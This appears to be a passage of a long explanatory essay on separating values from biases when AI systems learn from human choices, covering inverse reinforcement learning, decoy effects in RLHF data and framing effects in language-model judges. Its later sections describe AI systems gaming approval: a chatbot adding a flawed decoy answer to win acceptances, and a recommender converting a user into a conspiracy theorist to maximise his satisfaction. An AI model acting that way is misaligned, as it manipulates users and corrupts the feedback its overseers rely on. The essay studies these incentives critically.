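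Predictive accuracy also can't settle which explanation of a person's behaviour is right. The AI researcher Paul Christiano imagines a learner with a table of everything a person would do after any sequence of observations. The learner can predict the person perfectly, but acting on those predictions would only copy the person, mistakes included. To do better than the person, it needs to know which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, and perfect predictions don't show this.

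### Writing the bias down in advance

One way to separate biases from values is to tell the learner which biases to expect. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, a form of present bias in which a reward's value falls steeply over the first few moments of delay and more slowly after that.

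Their character Alice sets off for a vegetarian café but passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Suppose the café is worth 16 to her and a doughnut 10 (the numbers are invented), and she divides each value by one plus the number of steps to reach it. At the start, the shop is 3 steps away and the café 5, so the doughnut counts for 2.5 and the café for about 2.7. At the shop door, the doughnut counts for 10 and the café, 2 steps away, for about 5.3. A learner that accounts for this bias can infer from her route that she values the café more, although she ate the doughnut.

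In one test, Evans and colleagues gave their program data on someone who chose the doughnut shop on two trips out of three. The program still calculated a probability of 0.59 that this person preferred the café. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54 percent thought the person preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points, so opinion may have been evenly divided. The researchers used these human judgements as their standard for what the person really preferred, and they wanted future work to find an alternative.

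The program reaches its answer because its designers put the discounting in the planner. If the doughnut really is worth more to Alice when she can smell it, the discounting belongs in the reward function and she made no mistake. So the designers had to assume both that Alice discounts this way and that doing so is a bias.

Recent work on other biases also adds assumptions:

- *More Than Irrational* (2025) explains some irrational behaviour by imperfect memory. It assumes that the learner knows how the person's environment works, and acknowledges that its model of memory is probably too simple for realistic cases.
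- *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) recovers present bias from choices by restricting what can affect a person's utility and assuming that people foresee their own bias.
- *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) recovers a person's deliberate ranking from choices among two or three options, given a model of how two systems of thought combine to produce each choice.

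These methods can recover what they are designed to recover if their assumptions hold. But we need a further reason to think that, for example, a deliberate ranking is a better guide to someone's welfare than an impulsive one. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) gives human ratings of AI answers less weight when bias seems likely. It openly assumes that people have true preferences that bias can obscure, an assumption Bernheim and Sugden doubt.

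### What a wrong model of the bias costs

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work. A learner that wrongly assumed hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that the student could do it again.

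A learner can also be wrong about which options a person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) finds that some of these errors do much more harm than others. In the worst case, the person's choice is the worst for their actual goals among the options the learner thinks they had, so the learner updates towards the opposite of what they want.

How much a small error in the model of a person matters depends on the kind of error. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that a small bias designed by an adversary can make the inferred reward wrong by any amount. But they also identify conditions under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) finds, more pessimistically, that for a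 very wide class of models, even arbitrarily small errors make it impossible to guarantee an accurate result.

These findings are compatible, since a method can work well in ordinary cases without being guaranteed to work in every case. However, more data won't correct a wrong model. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers people who are slightly mistaken about their task and concludes that "No amount of demonstrations removes this bias", where the bias is the resulting error in the learned reward.

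### Learning the planner from tasks with known rewards

Shah and colleagues tried to avoid choosing a bias in advance. They simulated agents moving around small grids where a few squares carried rewards or penalties. Some agents were short-sighted, some gave in to temptation, some were too confident or too cautious, and some also moved partly at random. The researchers trained a neural network to model how each agent planned, then used it to infer the rewards on new grids.

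The researchers measured success by how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect if it relied on the inferred rewards. The averages over twelve kinds of agent were:

| What the program assumed or learned about the planner | Share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed that the agent plans perfectly | 67.0% |
| Assumed that the agent plans well, with random errors | 79.7% |
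| Learned the planner from grids with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Started from a perfect planner, then adjusted planner and rewards together | 86.4% |
| Learned planner and rewards together from no particular start | 2.6% |

The last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem in practice. With no constraint on the planner, the program could settle on any combination of planner and rewards that fitted the agents' behaviour. Yet this version best predicted what agents would do on new grids. It predicted 72.4 percent of moves by agents that planned perfectly, compared with 63.6 percent for the version that started from a perfect planner, and it also did best for the short-sighted, overconfident and overcautious agents. As Christiano's argument implies, accurate predictions were no sign that the program had found the right rewards.

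Learning the planner also introduced error, because the neural network planned imperfectly. For agents that planned perfectly, replacing the network with an exact model raised the score from 86.9 to 98.1 percent.

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, trained a program to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without this step, and scored close to the maximum on the same grids. In another test, a simulated robot arm only pointed towards the place where an object should go. The program inferred rewards from these gestures, and a second robot trained on those rewards learned to move the object there. It scored 0.82 on a scale where 1 means reaching the goal, compared with 0.90 for a robot trained on the true rewards. The program could also learn from an arm that reliably reached for the wrong place, because a consistent error can be reversed.

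These methods work only if the learner knows the reward in some tasks and people behave the same way in the others. The first condition is easy to meet in a simulation, where researchers write the rewards. The firm could try something similar by paying staff to pick the most valuable of several vouchers, with one already ticked. If people kept a ticked voucher that was worth less, the firm could measure the pull of the default. To apply that measurement to pensions, it would have to assume that defaults have the same pull there and that keeping the default is no more a matter of taste than it is with vouchers. Shah and colleagues call even the assumption that the planner stays the same across tasks very strong, because people may have different biases in different tasks.

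People also change as they learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies how to infer what someone wants while they are still learning how to get it, and notes that earlier work on imperfect choosers assumed their behaviour was fixed.

### Asking people, testing them and looking inside

Asking the starter whether January's choice was a mistake does not solve the problem by itself, because the answer is also something the starter does and so is already part of the policy. A planner that can produce any choice can also produce any statement. To learn from the answer, we have to assume that the starter's statements about mistakes are a better guide to their values than their choices are.

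Armstrong and Mindermann don't object to assumptions of this kind, which they call normative assumptions. They point out that people often agree about who is being irrational, and conclude that people must share some assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. But when Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about Allais's gambles in 1974, the participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of the questions can affect what people say about their own values. The learner therefore needs a rule for which statements to rely on, just as Nielsen and Rehbeck needed a reason to trust their participants' revised choices.

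A more active learner could change the situation and see how the person responds. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a user who repeatedly picks from several options, such as slot machines, and learns from the results. An observer sees the picks but not the payouts.

Suppose one machine pays out 80 percent of the time and another 40 percent, but the user notices only half of all wins. This user behaves exactly like an unbiased one whose machines pay out 40 and 20 percent of the time, so an observer can't tell the two users apart by watching longer. Making a machine fail several times in a row wouldn't help either, since both users see every loss.

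The same test can reveal confirmation bias. If users who already believe in a machine tend to remember its losses as wins, they will keep playing through a long enough run of losses, while unbiased users will give up. Biechy and colleagues show how to calculate a sufficient number of losses. No one yet knows whether an observer could detect confirmation bias without intervening.

The test works because the observer only has to distinguish two kinds of user, both of whom want to win. Someone who just liked the machine's lights and music would also keep playing, so the result is more useful for finding false beliefs than for deciding whether V is a taste.

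Armstrong and Mindermann also consider looking at how a person reaches a decision. In their example, a poker player, also called Alice, stays in a hand against Bob. She may want his money and think, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, from his confident manner, that he has the better hand. If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code to see which it was, but only if we knew what the parts of the program stood for, and nobody has labelled the parts of a human brain.

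### When only the sensible readings remain

The bound of half the worst case applies when any reward function might be the right one, but hardly anyone believes that the starter wants nothing or is trying to fail. We can exclude both readings if we assume that people want something and are reasonably good at getting it, as Shah and colleagues did when they started from a perfect planner. The bias and taste readings remain, but choosing the wrong one usually does much less harm.

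When a machine fills in the June form, the starter loses 1 if the machine picks the plan and V is a bias, or if it picks the pay and V is a taste. The two possible losses add up to 2, the extra value that V gives the default.

The same calculation works in general. Let x be the option with the highest u, and y the option with the highest u + V. If V is a bias, picking y loses u(x) − u(y). If V is a taste, picking x loses u(y) + V(y) − u(x) − V(x). These losses add up to V(y) − V(x), which is how much more V adds to y than to x. A machine given u and V can pick the option with the smaller possible loss, so it never loses more than half of this difference. If x and y are the same option, as they are for a colleague who takes the plan on either form, it loses nothing.

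For many defaults and decoys, then, the danger is much smaller than in Armstrong and Mindermann's worst case. But half of V can still be large, as it would be for the people who acted as if switching health insurance would cost them thousands of dollars.

Evans and colleagues mention a person who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. If the craving is a taste, a machine serving this person well should keep cigarettes in the house. If the craving is a bias, the machine should help them stop. Most of us would side with the wish to quit, and building that assumption into the machine is reasonable. People agree much less about whether to side with the starter's choice in January or in June.

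## What each view implies for AI systems that learn from choices

A company that trains a chatbot on people's choices also favors some of those choices over others, often without meaning to. In an invented example, it shows people two accurate answers to a question about insulating a loft. Answer A is short, and answer B is longer and covers more cases. Half the people choose each. On some screens the company adds a third answer, D, which is as short as A but contains an error. D is a decoy because A is clearly better than D, whereas B is more accurate than D but longer. Nobody chooses D, but on those screens 65 percent of people choose A and 35 percent choose B.

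The company might learn from these choices with a Bradley-Terry model. This gives every answer a score, r, and treats the gap between two scores as the only thing that affects how often people choose one answer over the other:

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores mean an even split. Working backwards, A's lead is the natural logarithm of the number of people who chose A divided by the number who chose B. If the company pools all its data, the lead depends on how many of the choices people made with D on the screen:

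| Choices made with D on the screen | Share choosing A | A's lead | How often the trained chatbot gives A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 20% | 53% | 0.12 | 77% |
| 80% | 62% | 0.49 | 99% |

The last column shows what happens when the company uses the scores for reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Engineers train the chatbot to give high-scoring answers, but penalise it for moving too far from how it answered before. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) gives the standard formula, which implies that training multiplies the odds of A against B by exp(lead/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. The table assumes that β is 0.1 and that the chatbot originally gave the two answers equally often. Training then turns a modest difference in how the company collected its data into a large difference in how often users see each answer.

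The 80 percent in the last row works much like the weight that Naik and Reck would have a planner give to a frame, except that nobody chose it as a weight. It may also be impossible to correct later. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that the datasets available for analysis typically contain the prompt, the answers compared and a label for the preferred one. If the company recorded only that A beat B, its engineers can't tell which choices people made with D in view.

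### How the question changes the feedback

The wording of a question can also change what a system learns. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught everyone the same scoring rules, then had them compare short paths taken by a delivery vehicle on a grid. They asked one group which path they preferred, another which had "better immediate outcomes", and a third which reflected "better decision-making".

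The question about outcomes moved people towards the path that had earned more points so far. The question about decisions moved them slightly towards the path that came closer to the best possible driving, but this could have been chance. Each group had only nine people. In a variant where tunnels sent the vehicle to random places, neither new wording had a clear effect in the intended direction. The evidence is stronger for the more direct approach of displaying a measure of each path's points or of its distance from the best driving. When the researchers did this, with about 40 people in each group, people's choices followed the measure they were shown.

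These people may not have made a mistake. Winning a lottery is a good outcome even if buying the ticket was a bad decision, so someone can sensibly rank two paths differently depending on which question they are asked. The engineer would be making a mistake by pooling answers to two questions as if they answered the same one.

Other changes in people's feedback are harder to defend. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two existing datasets for people who had rated the same thing differently. One person had scored a chatbot's routine reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases in which a person's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They judged that the person had no real view in 25 cases and had formed a preference on the spot in another 14.

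In the other dataset, people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were. When two requests meant the same thing, 71 percent of paired ratings were within 15 points of each other, but 17 percent were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to one request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to another. These figures come from only three pairs of requests, and the request rated 0 may have sounded more like engineering than sabotage. The greeting is better evidence that some feedback doesn't reflect a stable preference, because nothing about the exchange had changed.

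### Correcting for the bias

Someone who regards framing effects as mistakes would want the company to estimate the decoy's influence and remove it. If the engineers add a separate term for the decoy, D, they estimate A's lead as 0 without it and 0.62 with it, whatever the mix of screens. Subtracting the 0.62 leaves the two answers tied.

This assumes that people's choices on the screens without D show what they want. But D's error may have prompted people to check the other answers, and some may have found A clearer than they first thought. In that case, their choices on the screens with D would be a better guide to what they want.

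Ferrara and colleagues use a similar method for features of the answers themselves, such as length or the name in a signature. Their model adds a number for how much each rater favours answers with the feature. They prove that the votes determine how the raters differ from each other, but not how much bias they share.

Suppose one rater's votes favour long answers by 1.2 on the Bradley-Terry scale and another's favour them by 0.8. Length may be worth nothing, in which case these numbers are the raters' biases, or it may be worth 1.0, in which case the biases are 0.2 and −0.2. Both accounts predict the same votes, so Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity between values and biases remains even in a model this simple.

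By default, the method leaves the feature about as common as it was before training on the votes. The designer can instead set a target, such as equal use of men's and women's names. Ferrara and colleagues write that "which anchor is right is a normative decision".

They tested the method with simulated raters who favoured answers signed with certain names. Ordinary training on the votes raised the chatbot's probability of using a favoured kind of name from about 0.5 to 0.96, and the correction removed 81 to 95 percent of that shift. With 227 real raters, who tended to favour longer answers, the correction removed about half of the increase in length. Correcting for names is easy to justify, because a signature doesn't make advice any better. The case for correcting length is less clear, because some readers value the extra explanation that the correction could remove.

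Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, ask whether the "true" values behind people's answers correspond to anything real, and whether correcting the answers might throw away valuable information. They also ask whether someone could abuse such corrections to discard inconvenient feedback. For instance, a company that pays more to generate long answers would have a reason to call its users' preference for them a bias, and the users' votes couldn't show that the company was wrong.

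### A separate value for each context

If the preference for A is a taste that depends on context, the company should keep the 0.62 and apply it only where D is present. Economics and computer science already have models that can do this. *DeepHalo* (2026) splits an option's value into a part that doesn't depend on what else is available, a part due to each other option, a part due to each pair of other options, and so on. Fitting such a model to the loft answers would again give A a lead of 0 on its own, plus 0.62 from the decoy. As with V, this model and the one with a bias term fit the choices equally well.

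The chatbot then has to identify which context it is in. Raters compare two or three answers side by side, but a user normally sees one, so neither kind of rating screen matches the chatbot's actual use. Dividing contexts more finely would help only if the company had choices made in each one.

A more serious difficulty is that the system may be able to choose the context. Suppose it earns a point whenever a user accepts answer A. Adding D to the list would earn it 15 more points per 100 users, and the 15 additional users who accepted A would be recorded as satisfied.

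Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this incentive in a model where an AI system can influence a person's values. In one example, a recommender system can show conspiracy theories to a user, Bob. At first he never wants to see them and scores being shown one at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist who always wants more and scores each one at +100. A system that maximises Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each moment will convert him whenever it has more than two steps, because the later gains outweigh the first loss.

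Judging everything by Bob's original values would prevent this conversion, but it could also trap people in values they would have outgrown. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot trained on a user's initial preferences. If the user endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may encourage those patterns, even if the user would eventually have questioned them without its help.

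We can't tell from the numbers whether a change in someone's values is good for them. Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence can look desirable if the same mathematics is given a different story. For example, Bob's numbers would also fit someone who hates opera until a friend drags them to one. We also can't tell from Bob's choices how to weigh his earlier dislike against his later enjoyment. Kőszegi and Rabin found the same difficulty in comparing menus.

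### Acting only where choices agree

Under Bernheim and Rangel's approach, the system would rely on choices that don't conflict. If D never makes anyone stop choosing A, 50 people in every 100 choose A on both kinds of screen, 35 choose B on both, and 15 switch. The system can give the first group A and the second group B. It should ask the other 15 what they want, or avoid deciding for them.

The company can't tell from pooled votes who belongs to which group, so it would have to show the same people both kinds of screen, preferably some time apart. It could also let raters express uncertainty by accepting imprecise scores, such as "between 7 and 9", as Conitzer and colleagues suggest. If someone scores A between 6 and 8 and B between 7 and 9, the system could treat A and B as unranked instead of picking a winner.

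Leaving out inconsistent feedback can change whose views count. Ghafouri and colleagues found that people who rated harm less consistently also rated it lower, by about 13 points out of 100. Removing the least consistent people changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful in 18.6 percent of cases. Such filtering might make a chatbot safer, or it might exclude people with a more permissive but reasonable outlook. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether it leads to better systems.

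Raters can also be consistent and still disagree about what the question means. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. If each always applies their own meaning, both will pass a consistency test, but the company will be averaging answers to different questions.

The system could also become too cautious to be useful. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for a system that can influence its users, including one that rewards influence only when it is unambiguously desirable. They find that every objective either permits influence that people would object to or is too cautious. Under some of them, doing nothing is the only acceptable behaviour in many settings. A chatbot that does nothing leaves its user without an answer, and if it asks a follow-up question instead, the wording may influence the reply.

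### Leaving the choice to the user

Someone who follows Sugden would have the chatbot offer both A and B and let each user take whichever they want. The company wouldn't need to know why 15 people switch, since they could switch whenever they liked. Conitzer and colleagues describe voting rules that could produce such a list by picking a few answers that together reflect what different people want, rather than a single winner.

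The list still needs care, because near-copies can distort a vote even among people with fixed preferences. Conitzer and colleagues imagine a group in which 52 percent prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. If someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options, its supporters may split into two groups of 26 percent, leaving the Indian restaurant with the most first choices, at 48 percent. Chatbots can easily produce several nearly identical answers, so the same thing could happen with A and B.

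Even when a system offers a user the right two answers, it has to put one of them first. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) reports shopping experiments in which the order of the products shifted people's choices by 4 percentage points and nudges shifted them by 9.9. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue more broadly that asking people for their preferences helps to form them, so no interface is neutral. A company can randomise the order to avoid favouring either answer, but each user still sees only one order, which can affect their choice.

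Offering more choices can also defeat the purpose of an assistant. Someone who asks for help with a pension form may want to avoid spending an evening comparing plans. Sometimes a person wants fewer options. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a user asks her assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food, but later tells it to forget that and order a takeaway. Sugden's criterion favours letting her change her mind. But if she can always cancel her instruction, she loses the option of having an assistant that would hold her to it.

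### When language models stand in for people

Companies also have language models rate answers in place of people, which is cheaper and faster. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Most of them didn't define values and used preferences as a substitute. Smart and colleagues worry that replacing human raters with models will leave people with fewer ways to contest the values that end up in these systems.

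Using a model in place of people weakens the case for treating a reversal as a taste. If people really want something different when D is present, a system may have reason to give it to them. But if only the model's choice changes, satisfying that choice doesn't help people. A useful stand-in would have to change its choices when people do, in the same direction and by about the same amount.

The shopping experiments in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* tested 17 language models in more than 80,000 trials. Order, ratings, prices and nudges often affected the models three to ten times as much as they affected people, and some effects exceeded 90 percentage points. Responding to price isn't a bias, but a model that responds several times as strongly as the shopper is a poor substitute for the shopper. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) finds that models' estimates commonly move towards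 a number they have been shown, by amounts that vary from model to model.

Added options may even have the opposite effect. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) tests a commercial model on tasks such as sorting messages from bank customers. A new option tended to reduce support for the option it most resembled, whereas a decoy usually increases it. Adding a near-copy of an existing option changed the model's top choice for 15 percent of the banking messages. Sorting messages differs from choosing flats, and one category can resemble another without being a worse version of it. Still, a company couldn't assume that this model would respond to D as its users do.

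*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports the largest framing effect. The study gave 82 models a life-or-death vote in which anyone who chooses option A survives, while those who choose B survive only if enough others choose B too. The models chose B in 4.3 percent of trials when the wording stressed that A is safe for the chooser, and in 68.8 percent when it said that everyone will survive if most people choose B. The three Mistral models went from never choosing B to always choosing it, while the DeepSeek models' rate of choosing B rose only from 25 to 35 percent.

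Wang and Zhang call the two wordings logically equivalent, which is true except that the second doesn't cover an exact tie. The wordings may still convey different information in Sher and McKenzie's sense. B is a good choice only if many others choose it, and a voter who reads that B could save everyone may expect other readers to be drawn to it too. Some of the shift could therefore be reasonable. The shift would still mislead a company that used one of the wordings to find out how willing people are to take risks for each other.

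In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to separate framing from ordinary instability. They gave models moral dilemmas, court cases and decisions about which patient to treat first, then changed the descriptions while trying to keep the facts the same. On average, 28.6 percent of decisions flipped. In their main tests of three fairly small models, plain paraphrases flipped between 11 and 23 percent of decisions, so part of the effect is sensitivity to any rewording. Descriptions that emphasised particular values had a clearer effect, flipping 36 to 47 percent of decisions. But some of these descriptions arguably changed more than the emphasis. For example, a post with a harmful ideology became "a post unsafe for people" in one version and "a contested idea raising an open debate" in another.

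Hwang and colleagues reduced the number of flips by tying each model's decisions to a stable set of values. Their method applies the mistake view to models and has the same limitation, since a model can be consistently wrong.

The format of the question also affects which answer a model prefers. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, took answers that a model had rejected and made them more assertive, wordier or more flattering. This reversed the model's preference about 35 percent of the time when it compared two answers directly, but 9 percent of the time when it scored each answer separately. When both answers followed the instructions equally well, separate scores tied in 85 to 93 percent of cases, but direct comparisons tied in only 2 to 7 percent. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) also finds that models pick winners between answers they score almost equally.

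Stronger models have come out since Tripathi and colleagues ran their study, so the exact rates may be out of date. Their results resemble the human experiments in which decoys changed people's choices more than the prices people named. Scores aren't necessarily a better guide than choices, because a rater who gives nearly everything the same score will resist flattery but also miss small differences that matter to users.

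### Proposals beyond plain preferences

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that rankings and scores leave out too much. They object that a preference ranking doesn't show whether a choice came from a person's values or from an impulse, an addiction or social pressure. In their view, economists who exclude some choices still need a value judgement from outside the ranking to decide which. They are also dissatisfied with the written principles some companies give their models, because plain text doesn't specify what a value is or how values fit together.

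Their alternative is "thick models of value", which would record why people want things and how those reasons are related. In one of their examples, a health assistant learns that by "health" the person means vitality and joy rather than living as long as possible.

Knowing why people chose each loft answer could reveal a better answer that counting votes would not. Suppose people choose A because they want steps they can follow on a ladder, and choose B because they are worried about damp. The chatbot could then put short steps at the top and advice about damp underneath, which might suit both groups better than A or B.

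But people's reasons can also depend on the frame. Someone who chose A because of the decoy may not know it, and may say they like short answers. Somebody also has to decide which reasons express a value and which express an impulse. Edelman and colleagues want to restrict what can count as a value while leaving people free to decide which values to hold. They acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical.

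Kanwal and Tran focus on how preferences change. They distinguish short-term wants, practical goals, a person's sense of identity and more abstract values, and expect AI systems to influence all of these. The designer's task is then to limit that influence so that the changes are well informed, free from manipulation and acceptable to the person on reflection. This approach addresses Bob's conversion, which a fixed ranking can't represent. It also raises Sugden's question about Joe again, since Joe's view of the cake depended on when someone asked him. If Bob endorses his new beliefs on reflection, the designer needs a further reason to say that the recommender system harmed him.

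Ghafouri and colleagues more modestly propose that a company test people's ratings before combining them, by repeating some questions, rewording others and changing the order of the answers. It could then discount ratings that don't reflect a view, rewrite questions that people misunderstood, and treat preferences formed on the spot with caution. Repeating even a small share of the questions would help, and the company could start without a new theory of value.

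### Decisions on which all four views agree

Whichever view the company takes, it should record the context of each choice, including the wording of the question, the order of the answers and everything else on the screen. Without this record, it can't remove a bias, learn tastes that depend on context, find the choices that conflict or check which options people really had. It should also assign contexts at random and show some people the same options in more than one context. Otherwise, the mix of screens people see could determine the value of A without the company noticing.

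The company can then safely act on choices that stay the same across contexts, provided people understood what they were choosing. The 50 people who always choose A should get A, and the 35 who always choose B should get B. Nobody who wants a correct answer should get D. If some people chose A because they misread B, all four views favour explaining B and letting them choose again, since even a taste that depends on context should be a taste for what is on offer.

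Before replacing human raters with a language model, the company should test both on the same questions in the same range of contexts. Agreement on one kind of screen is not enough, because the model may respond very differently when the wording or the list of options changes.

The company also shouldn't reward a system for changing the context to win approval. If the chatbot adds D to get more people to accept A, then on the first view it is exploiting a bias. On the second, the extra acceptances may reflect a real taste, but they don't show that people are better off for seeing D. On the third, the choices conflict, so they can't justify the change. Sugden doesn't object to a longer list as such, but he objects to deception, and the company knows D is wrong. The simplest safeguard is to have a separate program choose at random which answers appear and in what order, so that the chatbot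 can't raise its score by arranging the screen.
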